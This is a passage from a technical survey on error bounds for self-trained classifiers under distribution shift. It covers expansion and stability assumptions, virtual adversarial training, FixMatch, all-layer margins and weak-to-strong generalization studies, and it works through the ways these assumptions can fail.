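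The uncovered bounds are more fragile. With expansion c₁ into S⁺ and c₂ into S⁻, the argument for Theorem 4.2 gives

err_T(g) ≤ R_T + (D − c₂α(1 − R_T))/(c₁(1 − α) − c₂α),

provided that the denominator is positive and the result is above q. For negative reviews the denominator is only 0.035, so each point of instability adds about 4.1 points. An instability of about 3% would raise the limit of 37% to 50%. The theorem's condition on D + R_T is even stricter and allows only about 2%. For positive reviews, each point adds 1.6 points, and the limit reaches 50% at an instability of about 11%. The appendix gives a simpler coefficient for R_T, but that one requires c₁ and c₂ to be closer together than they are for negative reviews.

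Average-case stability would not be easy to establish here either. The wrongly labelled positive reviews make up about 1.3% of all positive reviews, and η would have to be below that share if paraphrases spread evenly over the class. The close match between the covered bounds and the observed errors is therefore evidence that expansion explains much of the student's behaviour, but it does not certify a limit on the error.

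The relaxed condition of Wei and colleagues requires correctly labelled neighbours to outweigh every sizeable group of the teacher's mistakes. In the notation used here, the expansion factor from S⁻ into S⁺ must exceed α/(1 − α). In the experiment, the estimated factor was above the threshold for negative reviews (0.17 against 0.12) but below it for positive reviews (0.32 against 0.49), where the condition therefore appears to fail. Theorem 4.1 uses expansion in the other direction and needs only c > 0, although a small c gives a weak bound.

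### Later uses of the bounds

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Enables Fully Automated De Novo Training* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied Theorem 4.1 to the task of outlining each cell nucleus in images of rat brain tissue, including nuclei that overlap. The teacher was the Segment Anything Model, a general-purpose model for outlining objects, with its output filtered automatically. Because the theorem is about classification, the researchers treated each image patch centred on a nucleus as one input. They drew the true outlines on 100 tiles of the training image.

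Bai and colleagues measured a teacher error of 19%, a disagreement of 17%, an instability of 15% and an expansion factor of 0.43. Their bound of 32% includes instability, unlike the film-review figures. The student's observed error was 16% in the paper's table and 17% in its text. They call the bound reasonably close, but it is well above the teacher's error, so it does not predict the student's improvement on the teacher. It is also only slightly better than the 36% given by the triangle inequality. The tighter version of the theorem gives 25% for the same measurements.

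The theorem may not apply to these data. Its condition allows the student to disagree or be unstable on at most 26% of the inputs. The two measured shares add up to 32%, so the condition holds only if they overlap by at least 6 points. The labels are also outlines, and two slightly different outlines can both be acceptable, so "the same prediction" needs a definition that the theorem does not provide.

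Filtering pseudo-labels by confidence moves inputs from S to T. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) studied a drawback of this filtering in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* A small language model answered mathematics problems ten times each, and the researchers kept a problem only if enough of the answers agreed. Stricter thresholds made the labels more accurate but removed harder problems. Average difficulty, on a scale from 1 to 5, fell from 3.48 to 2.66, and the share of problems on counting and probability fell from 10.79% to 4.31%.

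The student's accuracy rose and then fell as the filter became stricter. With Llama 3 models on the MATH benchmark, it was 27.2% without filtering, 34.4% when at least 70% of the answers had to agree, and 22.6% when all of them had to. The teacher scored 23.8%. In a second stage, the researchers let the trained student answer the discarded problems and added its confident answers to the training set. This raised the best accuracy to 35.2%.

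Shi and colleagues explain the decline with the theorem for uncovered inputs, arguing that filtering lowers α but makes S and T less alike. The theorem does not require S and T to be similar, but hard problems may have few neighbours among the easy ones that remain, which would lower c. Suppose, with invented numbers, that filtering reduces α from 20% to 5% and D from 23% to 8%, but also reduces c from 0.8 to 0.3. For a perfectly stable student (q = 0), the limit on error for uncovered inputs then rises from 14.6% to 24.1%, even though the pseudo-labels are cleaner. The study measured difficulty, topics and accuracy but not expansion, so attributing the decline to weaker expansion is an interpretation.

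*DC-W2S* (Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues, 2026) adapted the tighter version of Theorem 4.1 to process reward models, which score each step of a language model's reasoning. Here the reasoning answered questions about how switching off one gene affects another. Six automatic sources labelled each step as correct or incorrect. Three prompted a language model to judge the step, and the other three used language models to continue the reasoning from that step and checked how often they reached the right final answer. The pseudo-label was the majority vote.

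Their theorem replaces the division into S⁺ and S⁻ with a probability p that the pseudo-label of a step is correct, and α becomes the average of 1 − p. The formula is otherwise unchanged. The theorem assumes robust expansion, neighbours with the same true label, and values of p that match how often the pseudo-labels are correct. The last assumption can fail, because sources that share a bias can agree on a wrong label. The agreement score is also not a probability. It equals one minus the variance of the six labels, so an even split still scores 0.75.

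The main experiments measured how well the reward model chose among eight candidate answers. A model trained on 100,000 selected examples achieved an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of about 64.5% on a cell line absent from its training data, compared with 64.0% for a model trained on all 351,000. This supports the selection method of Chan and colleagues more directly than it supports the error bound. The method uses the average agreement score of a step's 20 nearest neighbours. This average can be high even where neighbouring steps have opposite labels, as long as the sources agree on each one, so a high score is not evidence for the theorem's assumption that neighbours share a true label.

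## Training a stable student from finite data

The theorems describe a student that minimises counts of mistakes over a whole population, which no training program can do directly. Counts such as D(g) and R(g) stay constant under most small changes to the weights, so they provide no useful gradient. The program also has only a finite sample, and it cannot search all of B(x) for every input. Practical methods therefore use smooth losses, test one or a few points of B(x), and accept whatever solution the optimiser reaches.

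### Virtual adversarial training

Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, look for the small change to each input that most alters the classifier's output, then train the classifier to resist that change. Let p(x) be the class probabilities the classifier assigns to x. The penalty at x is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from p(x) to p(x + r), a measure of how much the probabilities differ, where r is the change of length at most ρ that makes this divergence largest. The search uses only the classifier's own predictions, so it works on unlabelled target inputs.

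It cannot start at r = 0, because the divergence has its minimum there and its gradient is zero. The procedure is as follows.

1. Draw a random direction and move x a tiny distance along it (10⁻⁶ in the experiments).
2. Compute the gradient of the divergence with respect to r at that point.
3. Rescale this gradient to length ρ and use it as r.
4. Compute the divergence between p(x) and p(x + r).
5. Average over the batch, add the result to the loss on the labelled data, and update the weights, treating r and p(x) as fixed.

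Close to x, the divergence is approximately ½rᵀHr, where H is its matrix of second derivatives. Step 2 multiplies the random direction by H, which turns it towards the direction of greatest sensitivity. With two classes, H has only one direction of sensitivity, so a single multiplication finds it. With more classes, repeating the step improves the approximation, but Miyato and colleagues found no substantial gain in accuracy. Training takes up to three times as long as without the penalty.

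The search matters because random noise rarely points in the worst direction. On handwritten digits with 100 labels, training against random changes gave an error of 6.81%, while training against computed changes of the same length gave 1.36%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the errors with 4,000 labels were 18.56% and 14.87%, respectively.

The label can change even when the divergence is small. In a two-class problem, if the probability of the predicted class falls from 51% to 49%, the label changes but the divergence is only 0.0008, whereas a fall from 99% to 60% gives a divergence of 0.46 without changing the label. The penalty tracks R(g) better when the network is confident. If the predicted class has a probability of at least 95% at x, any change of label within the ball requires a divergence of at least 0.49. By Markov's inequality, an average worst-case divergence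 of 0.01 would then limit the share of confident but unstable inputs to about 2%. However, the training program only approximates the worst case, so its loss cannot be used to guarantee this limit.

### FixMatch

*FixMatch* (Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues, 2020) uses augmentations instead of small balls. It was designed for semi-supervised learning, where labelled and unlabelled inputs come from the same distribution. With two domains, the labelled images come from the source and the unlabelled ones from the target. Each training step has five parts.

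1. Take a batch of labelled images and a larger batch of unlabelled ones, by default 64 and 448.
2. Make a weakly altered copy of each unlabelled image by shifting it by up to 12.5% and, for most datasets, mirroring it half of the time.
3. Run the current network on the weak copy. If its highest class probability is at least τ = 0.95, use that class as the pseudo-label. Otherwise ignore the image in this step.
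4. Make a strongly altered copy, with random distortions of colour and shape and a blanked-out patch, and compute the cross-entropy between the pseudo-label and the network's prediction for this copy.
5. Add the average of these losses, times a fixed weight, to the ordinary loss on the labelled images, and update the network.

The cross-entropy for one image is −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gives the pseudo-label. If the network gives the strong copy a different label, p is at most one half and the loss is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. So if the unlabelled loss averages 0.07 on held-out images, at most about 10% of them both pass the threshold and change label between the two copies. This is a form of average-case stability, since each image contributes one random strong copy.

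The choice of augmentations strongly affects accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with 250 labels, the full method had an error of 4.84%, which rose to 6.15% when the augmentations no longer blanked out a patch of each image. When the network was trained to predict on weakly augmented copies instead of strongly augmented ones, its accuracy peaked at 45% and then collapsed to 12%, close to chance for ten classes. This fits the role of expansion in the theory, because weak copies connect few images and leave the network mostly repeating its own labels. Computing the pseudo-labels from strong copies made training diverge.

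### What corresponds to the theory

| In the theorems | Virtual adversarial training | FixMatch |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the teacher | Cross-entropy on true labels or pseudo-labels | Cross-entropy on true source labels |
| Transformation set B(x) | Ball of radius ρ | All possible strong augmentations |
| Instability R(g) | Divergence at one approximate worst point | Cross-entropy at one random point |
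| Teacher | True labels, or a separate classifier | True source labels, plus the current network on the target |

Neither virtual adversarial training nor FixMatch solves the optimisation problems in the theorems. Wei and colleagues' objective is closest to virtual adversarial training on fixed pseudo-labels. FixMatch resembles Cai and colleagues' rule with true source labels as the teacher, except that FixMatch penalises instability instead of strictly limiting it.

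The confidence threshold has no counterpart in either theorem. R(g) counts every unstable input, but FixMatch's unlabelled loss leaves out inputs on which the network's confidence is below the threshold, and these often lie near a boundary between predicted labels. If 15% of target images fall below the threshold, the unlabelled loss can be zero while all 15% are unstable. In the earlier example with r = 2 and γ = 0.5, Cai and colleagues' bound becomes uninformative at an instability of about 1%. The closest theoretical treatments of the threshold are Lang and colleagues' division into covered and uncovered inputs and the coverage term in confidence-guided gradual training. In practice, a high threshold helps. Sohn and colleagues lost more than 1.5 points of accuracy with a low one and concluded that the accuracy of pseudo-labels matters more than their number.

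Cross-entropy also differs from a count of disagreements. A student that gives a pseudo-label a probability of 0.1% incurs a loss of 6.9, about as much as the total for ten inputs on which it gives the pseudo-label a probability of one half. The theorem for mostly correct teachers requires the student to contradict wrong pseudo-labels, but cross-entropy penalizes confident contradictions heavily. Wei and colleagues point out that where the student does not fit a pseudo-label, the loss discourages confidence, so the student's prediction there can still flip easily.

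The theorems also assume that training finds the minimum. Sohn and colleagues found that the choice of optimiser and the strength of weight decay, which keeps weights small, strongly affected their results. With one labelled image per class on CIFAR-10, their method's accuracy ranged from 48.58% to 85.32% across four sets of labelled images and four runs on each.

### From the sample to the population

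A flexible network can be stable at every training input and unstable almost everywhere else, so a finite-sample guarantee has to limit how much its stability on the training inputs can differ from its stability elsewhere. Wei and colleagues use the all-layer margin, which *Improved Sample Complexities for Deep Networks and Robust Classification* (2019) introduced. It measures the smallest disturbance, applied to all of a network's layers at once, that changes its prediction.

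Suppose the network has k layers with weight matrices W₁, …, W_k and an activation function φ between them. Add a disturbance δᵢ to each layer's output, scaled by the length of the layer before it:

h₁ = W₁x + δ₁‖x‖, and hᵢ = Wᵢφ(hᵢ₋₁) + δᵢ‖hᵢ₋₁‖ for later layers.

The all-layer margin m(F, x, y) is the smallest value of √(‖δ₁‖² + … + ‖δ_k‖²) for which the network F no longer predicts y. It is zero if F already predicts another class. For a two-class linear classifier, it equals the difference between the two scores divided by √2‖x‖, which is the usual margin relative to the size of the input.

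The stable version takes the worst case over the transformation set:

m_B(F, x) = min over x′ in B(x) of m(F, x′, g(x)).

It is zero at every unstable input, because some x′ in B(x) then has a different predicted label from x. The share of inputs with m_B at or below a positive threshold t is therefore at least R(g). Theorem 3.7 of Wei and colleagues estimates that share from n unlabelled training inputs. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all networks of the given form and all t > 0,

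R(g) ≤ (share of training inputs with m_B ≤ t) + Õ(Σᵢ √h · ‖Wᵢ‖_F / (t√n)) + ζ.

Here h is the largest layer width, ‖Wᵢ‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared weights in layer i, and ζ is a smaller term of order √((ln(1/δ) + k ln n)/n). A larger t reduces the second term but makes more training inputs count as unstable.

The proof uses the fact that disturbing a network's layers can have the same effect as slightly changing its weights. If two networks' weights differ by a total of s, their margins at any input differ by at most s, so a network with margin above t keeps its prediction under every weight change smaller than t. A finite list of networks, spaced according to t, can then stand in for all the others. This list gets longer as the weights grow relative to t, and a longer list requires more data to ensure that the sample represents the population for every network on it.

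*Improved Sample Complexities for Deep Networks and Robust Classification* contrasts the all-layer margin, whose complexity adds across layers, with the ordinary output margin, whose complexity multiplies. For ten layers that each stretch distances by a factor of 2, the sum is 20 and the product is 1,024. Depth can still matter, because a network that strongly amplifies disturbances on the actual data has a small all-layer margin.

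The same reasoning applies to disagreement with the teacher, so both terms of the objective can use training data. In Cai and colleagues' theorem, sampling error increases μ and adds a further term, and the theorem multiplies both. In the earlier example with c = 2, each 0.1 percentage point that sampling adds to μ raises the published limit by 9.6 percentage points.

### Why dimension need not be fatal

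A nearest-neighbour method needs the sample itself to be connected. In the earlier Gaussian example with 10,000 dimensions, a sample would need about 10^9,668 inputs before one could expect it to contain a single pair of neighbours.

The margin bound has no such requirement, because it concerns the network's behaviour between sampled points. Suppose two Gaussian classes have centres 0.1 apart, ρ is 0.005, and a linear classifier with ‖W‖_F = 1 has its boundary halfway between them. At t = 0.02, about 0.6% of inputs have a stable margin below the threshold. If h = 10,000 and we ignore constants and logarithms, the second term falls to 1% at n = 2.5 × 10¹¹. This sample is enormous, but the required size grows as a power of the dimension instead of exponentially.

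This advantage requires that some network fit the true labels with a large margin. If the margin of every network that fits them shrank exponentially with dimension, the required sample size would grow exponentially too. Expansion and separation do not rule this out, so a large margin is an additional assumption.

### Are the numbers informative?

The formula gives no useful number for real networks. A modest hypothetical network might have ten layers, each 512 units wide and with ‖Wᵢ‖_F = 10. With t = 0.1 and 50,000 training inputs, the formula's second term is about 100 before constants and logarithms, but an error rate cannot exceed 1. Reducing the term to 0.01 would take about 5 trillion inputs.

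Other bounds for adapted networks have similar problems. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, list 25 papers with such bounds, none of which had computed its whole bound. They evaluated four bounds on digit and X-ray images, though not the all-layer-margin bound. All four exceeded 100% in their basic form, and the sampling-error terms caused much of the excess.

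Some bounds became tight after researchers used part of the data to choose a reference network and based the bound on how far the weights moved from it during further training. The tightest bound they could fully estimate used importance weighting, so it cannot handle subpopulations that are missing from the source domain.

Held-out data can bound a particular student's stability without using weight norms, as in the pairing bound. Choosing the best of 20 students on the same 10,000 held-out inputs raises the Hoeffding allowance only from 1.2 to 1.7 percentage points, regardless of network size. The margin theorem explains how training on a sample can produce population stability, but held-out data are better for quantifying it.

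### Do the components improve accuracy?

Wei and colleagues tested their objective by adding one component at a time. They first trained a new network, the student, on the source classifier's pseudo-labels. They then added virtual adversarial training, and next perturbed three hidden layers to enlarge the all-layer margin. Finally, they dropped a growing share of the pseudo-labels, starting with those the student fitted worst, and trained it to be confident on those inputs instead. The table gives target accuracy in per cent.

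| Shift | Source only | Pseudo-labels | + adversarial | + hidden layers | + ignoring labels | No pseudo-labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits to house numbers | 35.8 | 38.3 | 41.7 | 42.5 | 46.8 | 20.6 |
| Handwritten digits to digits on coloured backgrounds | 57.3 | 60.7 | 79.8 | 81.4 | 93.8 | 28.9 |
| House numbers to handwritten digits | 85.4 | 92.3 | 97.6 | 97.9 | 98.9 | 83.2 |
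| Synthetic digits to house numbers | 86.3 | 90.6 | 93.4 | 93.8 | 94.8 | 83.6 |
| Synthetic to real traffic signs | 77.8 | 85.7 | 90.5 | 93.0 | 95.4 | 42.8 |
| STL-10 to CIFAR-10 photographs | 58.7 | 62.0 | 62.3 | 63.9 | 67.0 | 67.6 |

Every component helped on every shift, but these accuracies are optimistic because the researchers chose settings and stopping times by accuracy on labelled target data, which a user without target labels could not do. Most entries also come from a single run.

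Accuracy also improved in cases the theorem does not cover. The theorem requires that the teacher mislabel no more than a third of any class. In three of the six shifts, the teacher mislabelled more than 40% of the target, so it must have exceeded that limit in at least one class. The largest gain in accuracy, from 57.3% to 93.8%, came in one of these three shifts.

The last column shows results for a student trained on the true source labels and trained to be stable and confident on the target, without pseudo-labels. This method resembles Cai and colleagues' approach, but it did worse than source training alone on five shifts, probably because small pixel changes do not connect handwritten digits to photographed house numbers, so the source labels cannot spread to the target. Wei and colleagues note that earlier work achieved strong results with a similar objective that also matched the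 two domains' features.

### The 2021 test on subpopulation shift

Cai and colleagues tried to provide this connection through pretrained features. They used ENTITY-30, which groups ImageNet photographs into 30 broad classes with eight subclasses each. A random split puts some subclasses of each class in the source and the rest in the target, so "insect" can have flies in one domain and leafhoppers in the other. The task had 157,487 labelled source images and 150,341 unlabelled target images.

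All methods started from a ResNet-50 network pretrained with SwAV, which learns without labels by assigning altered copies of an image to the same cluster. DANN and MDD are distribution-matching methods, which learn features that make the two domains hard to tell apart.

| Method | Source accuracy | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Source training | 91.9% | 56.7% |
| DANN | 92.8% | 61.0% |
| MDD | 92.7% | 64.0% |
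| FixMatch | 90.9% | 72.6% |

The comparison favours FixMatch in two ways. Cai and colleagues chose its loss weight from three values but ran the other two methods with default settings. They also added distribution alignment, which pushes the predicted class shares on the target towards those of the source. This assumes that the two domains have similar class shares, which was true here by construction. Without alignment, FixMatch reached 68.5%, reducing its lead over MDD from 8.6 to about 4.5 points.

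The pretraining data also included the unlabelled images of both domains, so pretraining may already have brought the features of related subclasses closer together. The experiment did not measure expansion or worst-case instability. It shows that consistency training can work well under subpopulation shift, but the target error of 27% is still three times the source error.

On older benchmarks, where the domains differ mainly in style, Cai and colleagues applied FixMatch to networks already trained with MDD. Average accuracy rose from 89.2% to 89.8% on Office-31, a set of office objects photographed in three settings, and from 68.0% to 69.6% on Office-Home. On Office-Home, the gain was as high as 3.2 points when adapting from clip art to products or photographs, but zero from products to clip art. These results support combining the two methods, but don't show that one can replace the other.

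### Current pretrained models

It is not yet clear whether FixMatch keeps its advantage on current pretrained models. The most relevant evidence concerns semi-supervised learning within a single domain. In *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, Zhang, Mai and colleagues (2025) tested FixMatch and three later methods on the widely used pretrained image models CLIP and DINOv2. They chose six datasets on which the models' unadapted features performed poorly, because a linear classifier on DINOv2 features already reached 91.7% on CIFAR-10. They also selected all settings without using extra labels.

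Zhang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on the few labelled images alone often matched or beat methods that also used unlabelled images. Updating only a small part of the network improved both approaches, and they then performed about equally well. Zhang and colleagues suggest that noisy training signals from unlabelled data can damage what the model learned in pretraining. Self-training still helped when they combined pseudo-labels from several fine-tuned models, and it then beat the existing methods on most tasks.

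The result does not transfer directly to a shifted target, because labelled images from the same domain provide information that source labels may lack. Work on gradual shifts offers little more guidance. *SWAT* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) improved on gradual self-training by adding distribution matching, but on small benchmarks and without current pretrained models. A fair test would compare source-only fine-tuning, distribution matching and consistency training from the same pretrained model, without using target labels for tuning.

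Until such a test exists, the fine-tuned source classifier is the baseline that a self-trained student should beat. The direct count for teachers that are reliable only on the source also applies to this classifier, so self-training is optional if certification shows that the classifier is already stable enough on both domains.

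## How the assumptions fail and how to notice

Certification can show that a classifier is stable enough for a bound, but not that the bound's other conditions hold. When one of those conditions fails, the formula still returns a number, which can be far below the true error.

### A target group with no source partner

Suppose dogs and cats each make up half of both domains. All source dogs are poodles, while 40% of target dogs are Labradors, and no chain of neighbours links the two breeds. A student mislabels 1% of the source and calls every Labrador a cat. Its instability on the even mix of source and target is at most 0.2%. Someone who treats dogs and cats as two components with c = 2 and r = 1 would use the direct count for two classes and get

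err_T(g) ≤ 1% + 2 × (2 × 0.2%) = 1.8%.

The actual error is at least 20%, because Labradors make up a fifth of the target. Expansion fails because the Labradors have no neighbours outside their own group, so c is 1. The user sees a low source error and very stable predictions, as they would with a good student.

The earlier test, in which a stable classifier h learns to tell source inputs from target inputs, can reveal this failure using unlabelled data. Here h can label the Labradors "target" and everything else "source". Labradors make up 10% of the mix, so if h is unstable on only 0.1% of the mix, c is at most about 1.01. The overall accuracy of h, only 60% here, is a poor guide because the test depends on whether h stably singles out any group of target inputs.

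A gap does not prove that the student is wrong about the group, so the next step is to label a few of the group's members. Labeling random target examples is less efficient. Fourteen random examples have a 96% chance of including a Labrador, but it takes 149 to have a 95% chance of including a member of a group that makes up 2% of the target.

### A wrong majority label

Stability makes a student follow the teacher's majority label within each connected group, which helps only if that label is right. Suppose there are two classes, and one group makes up 10% of the target domain. The teacher mislabels 60% of that group and 10% of every other group, so its overall error is 6% + 9% = 15%. A perfectly stable student that follows each majority corrects every mistake outside that group but mislabels everything in it. Overall error falls to 10%, so the average doesn't reveal that error within the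 group has risen from 60% to 100%.

Training even favours this student over one that labels every input correctly, because this student disagrees with the teacher on 13% of inputs and the correct one would disagree on 15%. In Cai and colleagues' theorem, the teacher margin is negative if the teacher makes the same mistakes on the source. In Wei and colleagues' theorem, if the group is a whole class, the teacher's error on that class exceeds the limit of one third. If the group is an isolated part of a class, expansion can fail instead.

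If the problem also occurs on the source, one can detect it with labelled source data and remove it by using the true source labels as the teacher. If it occurs only on the target, one can at most use unlabelled data to find groups worth checking, where the teacher labelled similar inputs inconsistently but the student gives them all the same label. If such a group is truly connected, a very stable student is either right about nearly all its members or wrong about nearly all of them, so labelling two or three is usually enough to tell which.

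### Weak teachers on unfamiliar data

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues measured how much less useful a teacher's labels become when the teacher labels an unfamiliar domain. They trained the teacher, an old and small image network called AlexNet, on ordinary ImageNet photographs and then used it to label 19 kinds of corrupted ones. The student was a linear classifier on the features of DINO ViT-B/8, a much stronger pretrained network. On 11 of the 19 kinds, the student was less accurate than its teacher.

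Their remedy, RAVEN, uses several teachers that differ in their random starting weights.

1. Train the student only on the inputs that all teachers label alike, giving each teacher equal weight.
2. Continue on all inputs, using a weighted average of the teachers' predictions as the pseudo-label.
3. Alternate between updating the student and updating the teachers' weights, both to reduce the cross-entropy between the student's prediction and that average.

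Without the first step, the student could put most weight on whichever teacher best matches the student's predictions before training. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and both ensemble columns use three teachers.

| Data | Teacher | Student, one teacher | Student, equal weights | Student, RAVEN | Student, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wild animals, new camera sites | 43.8 | 46.8 | 49.4 | 52.8 | 94.8 |
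| Tissue images, new hospitals | 66.9 | 67.8 | 72.2 | 73.7 | 97.9 |
| Satellite images, other years | 26.2 | 25.7 | 27.5 | 29.5 | 59.7 |
| ImageNet, no shift | 54.9 | 66.8 | 67.1 | 67.9 | 74.5 |

Without a shift, a student with one teacher closed about 61% of the gap between its teacher and a student trained on true labels. Under the three shifts, it closed 1.8% on average. RAVEN closed 16.1%, compared with 10.4% for equal weights. Jeon and colleagues report RAVEN's gain over equal weights as a 55% improvement, but the average gain in accuracy is about 2.3 points.

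RAVEN usually gave the most weight to the most accurate teacher, without using true labels. RAVEN cannot repair a mistake that all teachers share, because the first step then trains the student on that mistake. The teachers were wrong on more than half of the images in both the animal and satellite sets, so the theorem for mostly correct teachers could not have applied to either set.

### Classes that touch

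The separation assumption fails when classes have no gap between them, such as portraits of people under and over 40, because the true label changes within the neighbourhoods of many inputs. If each class is well connected, the user notices the failure because the bound becomes too large to be useful. Stronger stability training either leaves instability high or makes the classifier merge the two classes.

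The failure can stay hidden if one class also has a gap inside it. Suppose class A fills the interval from 0 to 1, and class B fills the intervals from 1 to 1.4 and from 1.6 to 2.2, all with equal density. With ρ = 0.05, the true labelling is unstable on 5% of inputs. A student that switches from A to B at 1.5 is stable on every input, but it mislabels everything between 1 and 1.4, which is 20% of the data. Stability training pushes the student toward the boundary at 1.5 unless the training labels contradict that boundary strongly enough.

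Source labels from the stretch between 1 and 1.4 would reveal the mistake. If that stretch occurs only in the target, a person can examine inputs where a classifier trained without the stability penalty changes its prediction between two nearby versions, and judge whether the true label changes too. If the label often changes, the classes touch. A smaller radius may separate them again, but it would connect fewer inputs.

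### A true label that changes between domains

All the theorems assume that an input's true label doesn't depend on its domain. This assumption fails if the source labels a motorcycle and its rider as a vehicle, but the authority running the target cameras labels them as a person. If vehicles by the source's definition make up half of each domain, and motorcycles are 90% of those in the target, a classifier that is perfect by the source's definition has a target error of 45%.

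When the target domain defines the labels differently, the classifier's source error and instability can both be zero, and the pictures are unchanged. No unlabelled sample can reveal the new definition, for the same reason that none can separate two worlds with opposite labels. A few target labels can, since at least one of five chosen at random will contradict the classifier with a probability of 95%. But they have to come from someone who applies the target's definition, because the people who labelled the source would repeat the old one.

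### Predictions that rest on a misleading feature

Suppose a classifier has to distinguish zeros from ones, which appear in equal numbers. In the source, 95% of zeros are red and 95% of ones are green. In the target, colour has nothing to do with the digit. A classifier that uses only colour has a source error of 5% and a target error of 50%, and small pixel changes never alter its prediction.

The bound still holds if the components are chosen correctly. Green zeros make up 2.5% of the source and 25% of the target, so r is 10. With the true source labels as the teacher, the direct count gives 10 × 5% = 50%, which equals the actual error. Putting red and green zeros in one component would lower r to 1 and the limit to 5%, but expansion would then fail because small pixel changes do not make red digits neighbours of green ones.

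Recolouring the images does connect them, and it raises the classifier's instability from 0 to 100%. This check needs no labels, but someone has to suspect first that the classifier relies on colour. A misleading feature that nobody thinks to vary, such as a hospital's scanner settings, can go unnoticed until target labels are available.

#### When self-training drops the feature

Self-training can sometimes remove a misleading feature without using a neighbourhood. Chen, Wei and colleagues, in *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift* (2020), studied a classifier that predicts the label from the sign of a linear score, w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂. The signal features x₁ determine the label, while the misleading features x₂ are Gaussian and independent of the label on the target. Training starts from the source classifier and uses only unlabelled target inputs. Each step reduces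 the average of exp(−|score|), which is small when predictions are confident, and then rescales the weights to length 1. This is equivalent to pseudo-labelling that relabels the inputs after every step.

The loss does not penalise reliance on x₂ directly. The effect of x₂ depends on the signal score m = w₁·x₁, because the total score varies around m with standard deviation σ, which grows with the weight on x₂. At m = 0, raising σ from 0.5 to 1 reduces the expected loss from 0.70 to 0.52, since the extra variation moves scores away from zero. At m = 3, the same change increases the loss from 0.056 to 0.081. One input at m = 0 therefore outweighs about seven inputs at m = 3, and about 7,500 at m = 10, where the loss is almost flat. So training can increase the reliance on x₂ even if most predictions are correct and extremely confident.

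The theorem excludes such cases by assuming that the signal features form well-separated clusters, each with a single peak and neither too wide nor too narrow. The starting classifier must also be fairly accurate on the target and rely only moderately on x₂. The length of w₂ then falls below any chosen ε after about log(1/ε) steps, given about 1/ε⁴ unlabelled inputs, ignoring constants. The general theorem does not bound the final error, but when there is a single Gaussian signal feature, training approaches the best possible classifier.

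Chen and colleagues tested the idea with neural networks.

| Task and misleading feature | Target accuracy before | Target accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Gender in celebrity portraits, hair colour | 81% | 88% |
| Ten digits, colour matching the label in 95% of source images | 82% | 91% |
| Digits in two groups, colour | 94% | 96% |
| Ten digits, colour matching the label in 97% of source images | 72% | 67% |

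On the two groups of digits, self-training corrected 349 of 10,000 test images and introduced 86 new mistakes. In the last row, the starting classifier relied too much on colour, and self-training made it worse. A user without target labels cannot tell that row from the second one. Labelling about 190 randomly chosen target examples would be enough to distinguish an accuracy of 82% from one of 72%, with a 5% risk of error either way.

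### Robust models need not transfer better

Low instability may not be a good sign in itself. Earlier experiments had suggested that adversarially trained models transfer better to new domains, but Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argue in *Adversarially Robust Models may not Transfer Better* that robustness is neither necessary nor sufficient for better transfer. If real inputs lie on a thin surface within the space of all possible inputs, an attack can move an input off the surface, but natural data from either domain stays on it. A model can then behave arbitrarily badly just off the surface without losing accuracy on either domain.

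They explain this by regularisation, which limits the functions that training can produce. They split a network into a feature extractor and a last layer, and measure transfer by refitting the last layer on labelled target data. Each possible extractor has a best achievable loss on the source and another on the target. The largest difference between the two, across all possible extractors, bounds how much worse the refitted model does on the target than the original did on the source. Stronger regularisation leaves fewer possible extractors, so this bound cannot rise. Adversarial training also regularises, which would explain why robust models often transfer well.

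Xu and colleagues transferred ResNet-18 networks from CIFAR-10 to photographed house numbers and from ImageNet to CIFAR-10, varying the size of the last layer's weights during source training. Larger last-layer weights allow a smaller feature extractor, which improved relative transfer, but they made the whole network easier to attack. Across these networks, the correlation between robustness and transfer was about −0.9.

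The transfer score was target accuracy minus source accuracy, compared with the same difference for an ordinary network. This score can rise because source accuracy falls. For example, a network that drops from 95% to 85% on the source and from 50% to 48% on the target gains 8 points. Many of the regularised networks did improve in absolute target accuracy, but strong regularisation sometimes reduced it. The study used target labels and did no self-training, so it does not contradict the bounds. But it is a reason not to treat a lower R(g) as evidence of lower target error when nobody has checked the other conditions.

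### Disagreement discrepancy

A different kind of bound assumes that the true labelling is no worse for the classifier than the worst simple alternative. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, compare how often two classifiers disagree in the two domains:

Δ(g, h) = P_{x∼T}[g(x) ≠ h(x)] − P_{x∼S}[g(x) ≠ h(x)].

If h is the true labelling, this is the target error minus the source error, so err_T(g) = err_S(g) + Δ(g, g⋆). Nobody can compute Δ(g, g⋆) without target labels. Instead, one trains a critic h to agree with g on the source and disagree with it on the target. The critic is a linear classifier on the network's features, or on its logits, the class scores that the network outputs. The assumption is that

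Δ(g, g⋆) ≤ Δ(g, h).

With n_S source and n_T target inputs held back from training, it follows with probability at least 1 − δ that

err_T(g) ≤ err_S(g) + Δ(g, h) + √((n_S + 4n_T) ln(1/δ) / (2n_S n_T)),

where the first two terms on the right are the held-out estimates. Suppose the source error is 5% and the critic disagrees with g on 2% of the source and 20% of the target. With 10,000 inputs from each domain and δ = 1%, the limit is 5% + 18% + 3.4% = 26.4%. With only 68 target inputs, the last term alone would be 18.7%.

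Rosenfeld and Garg tested the bound on 11 image benchmarks, including the ENTITY-30 task that Cai and colleagues used, and on networks including FixMatch students. In the table, coverage is the share of cases where the true error stayed within the predicted limit, and mean error is the average distance between the predicted and true error, in percentage points. Domain-adversarial training is the kind of distribution matching that DANN performs.

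| Method | Coverage, other training | Mean error, other training | Coverage, domain-adversarial | Mean error, domain-adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold (Garg and colleagues) | 30.0% | 6.7 | 18.3% | 8.4 |
| Critic on features | 100% | 28.1 | 100% | 19.2 |
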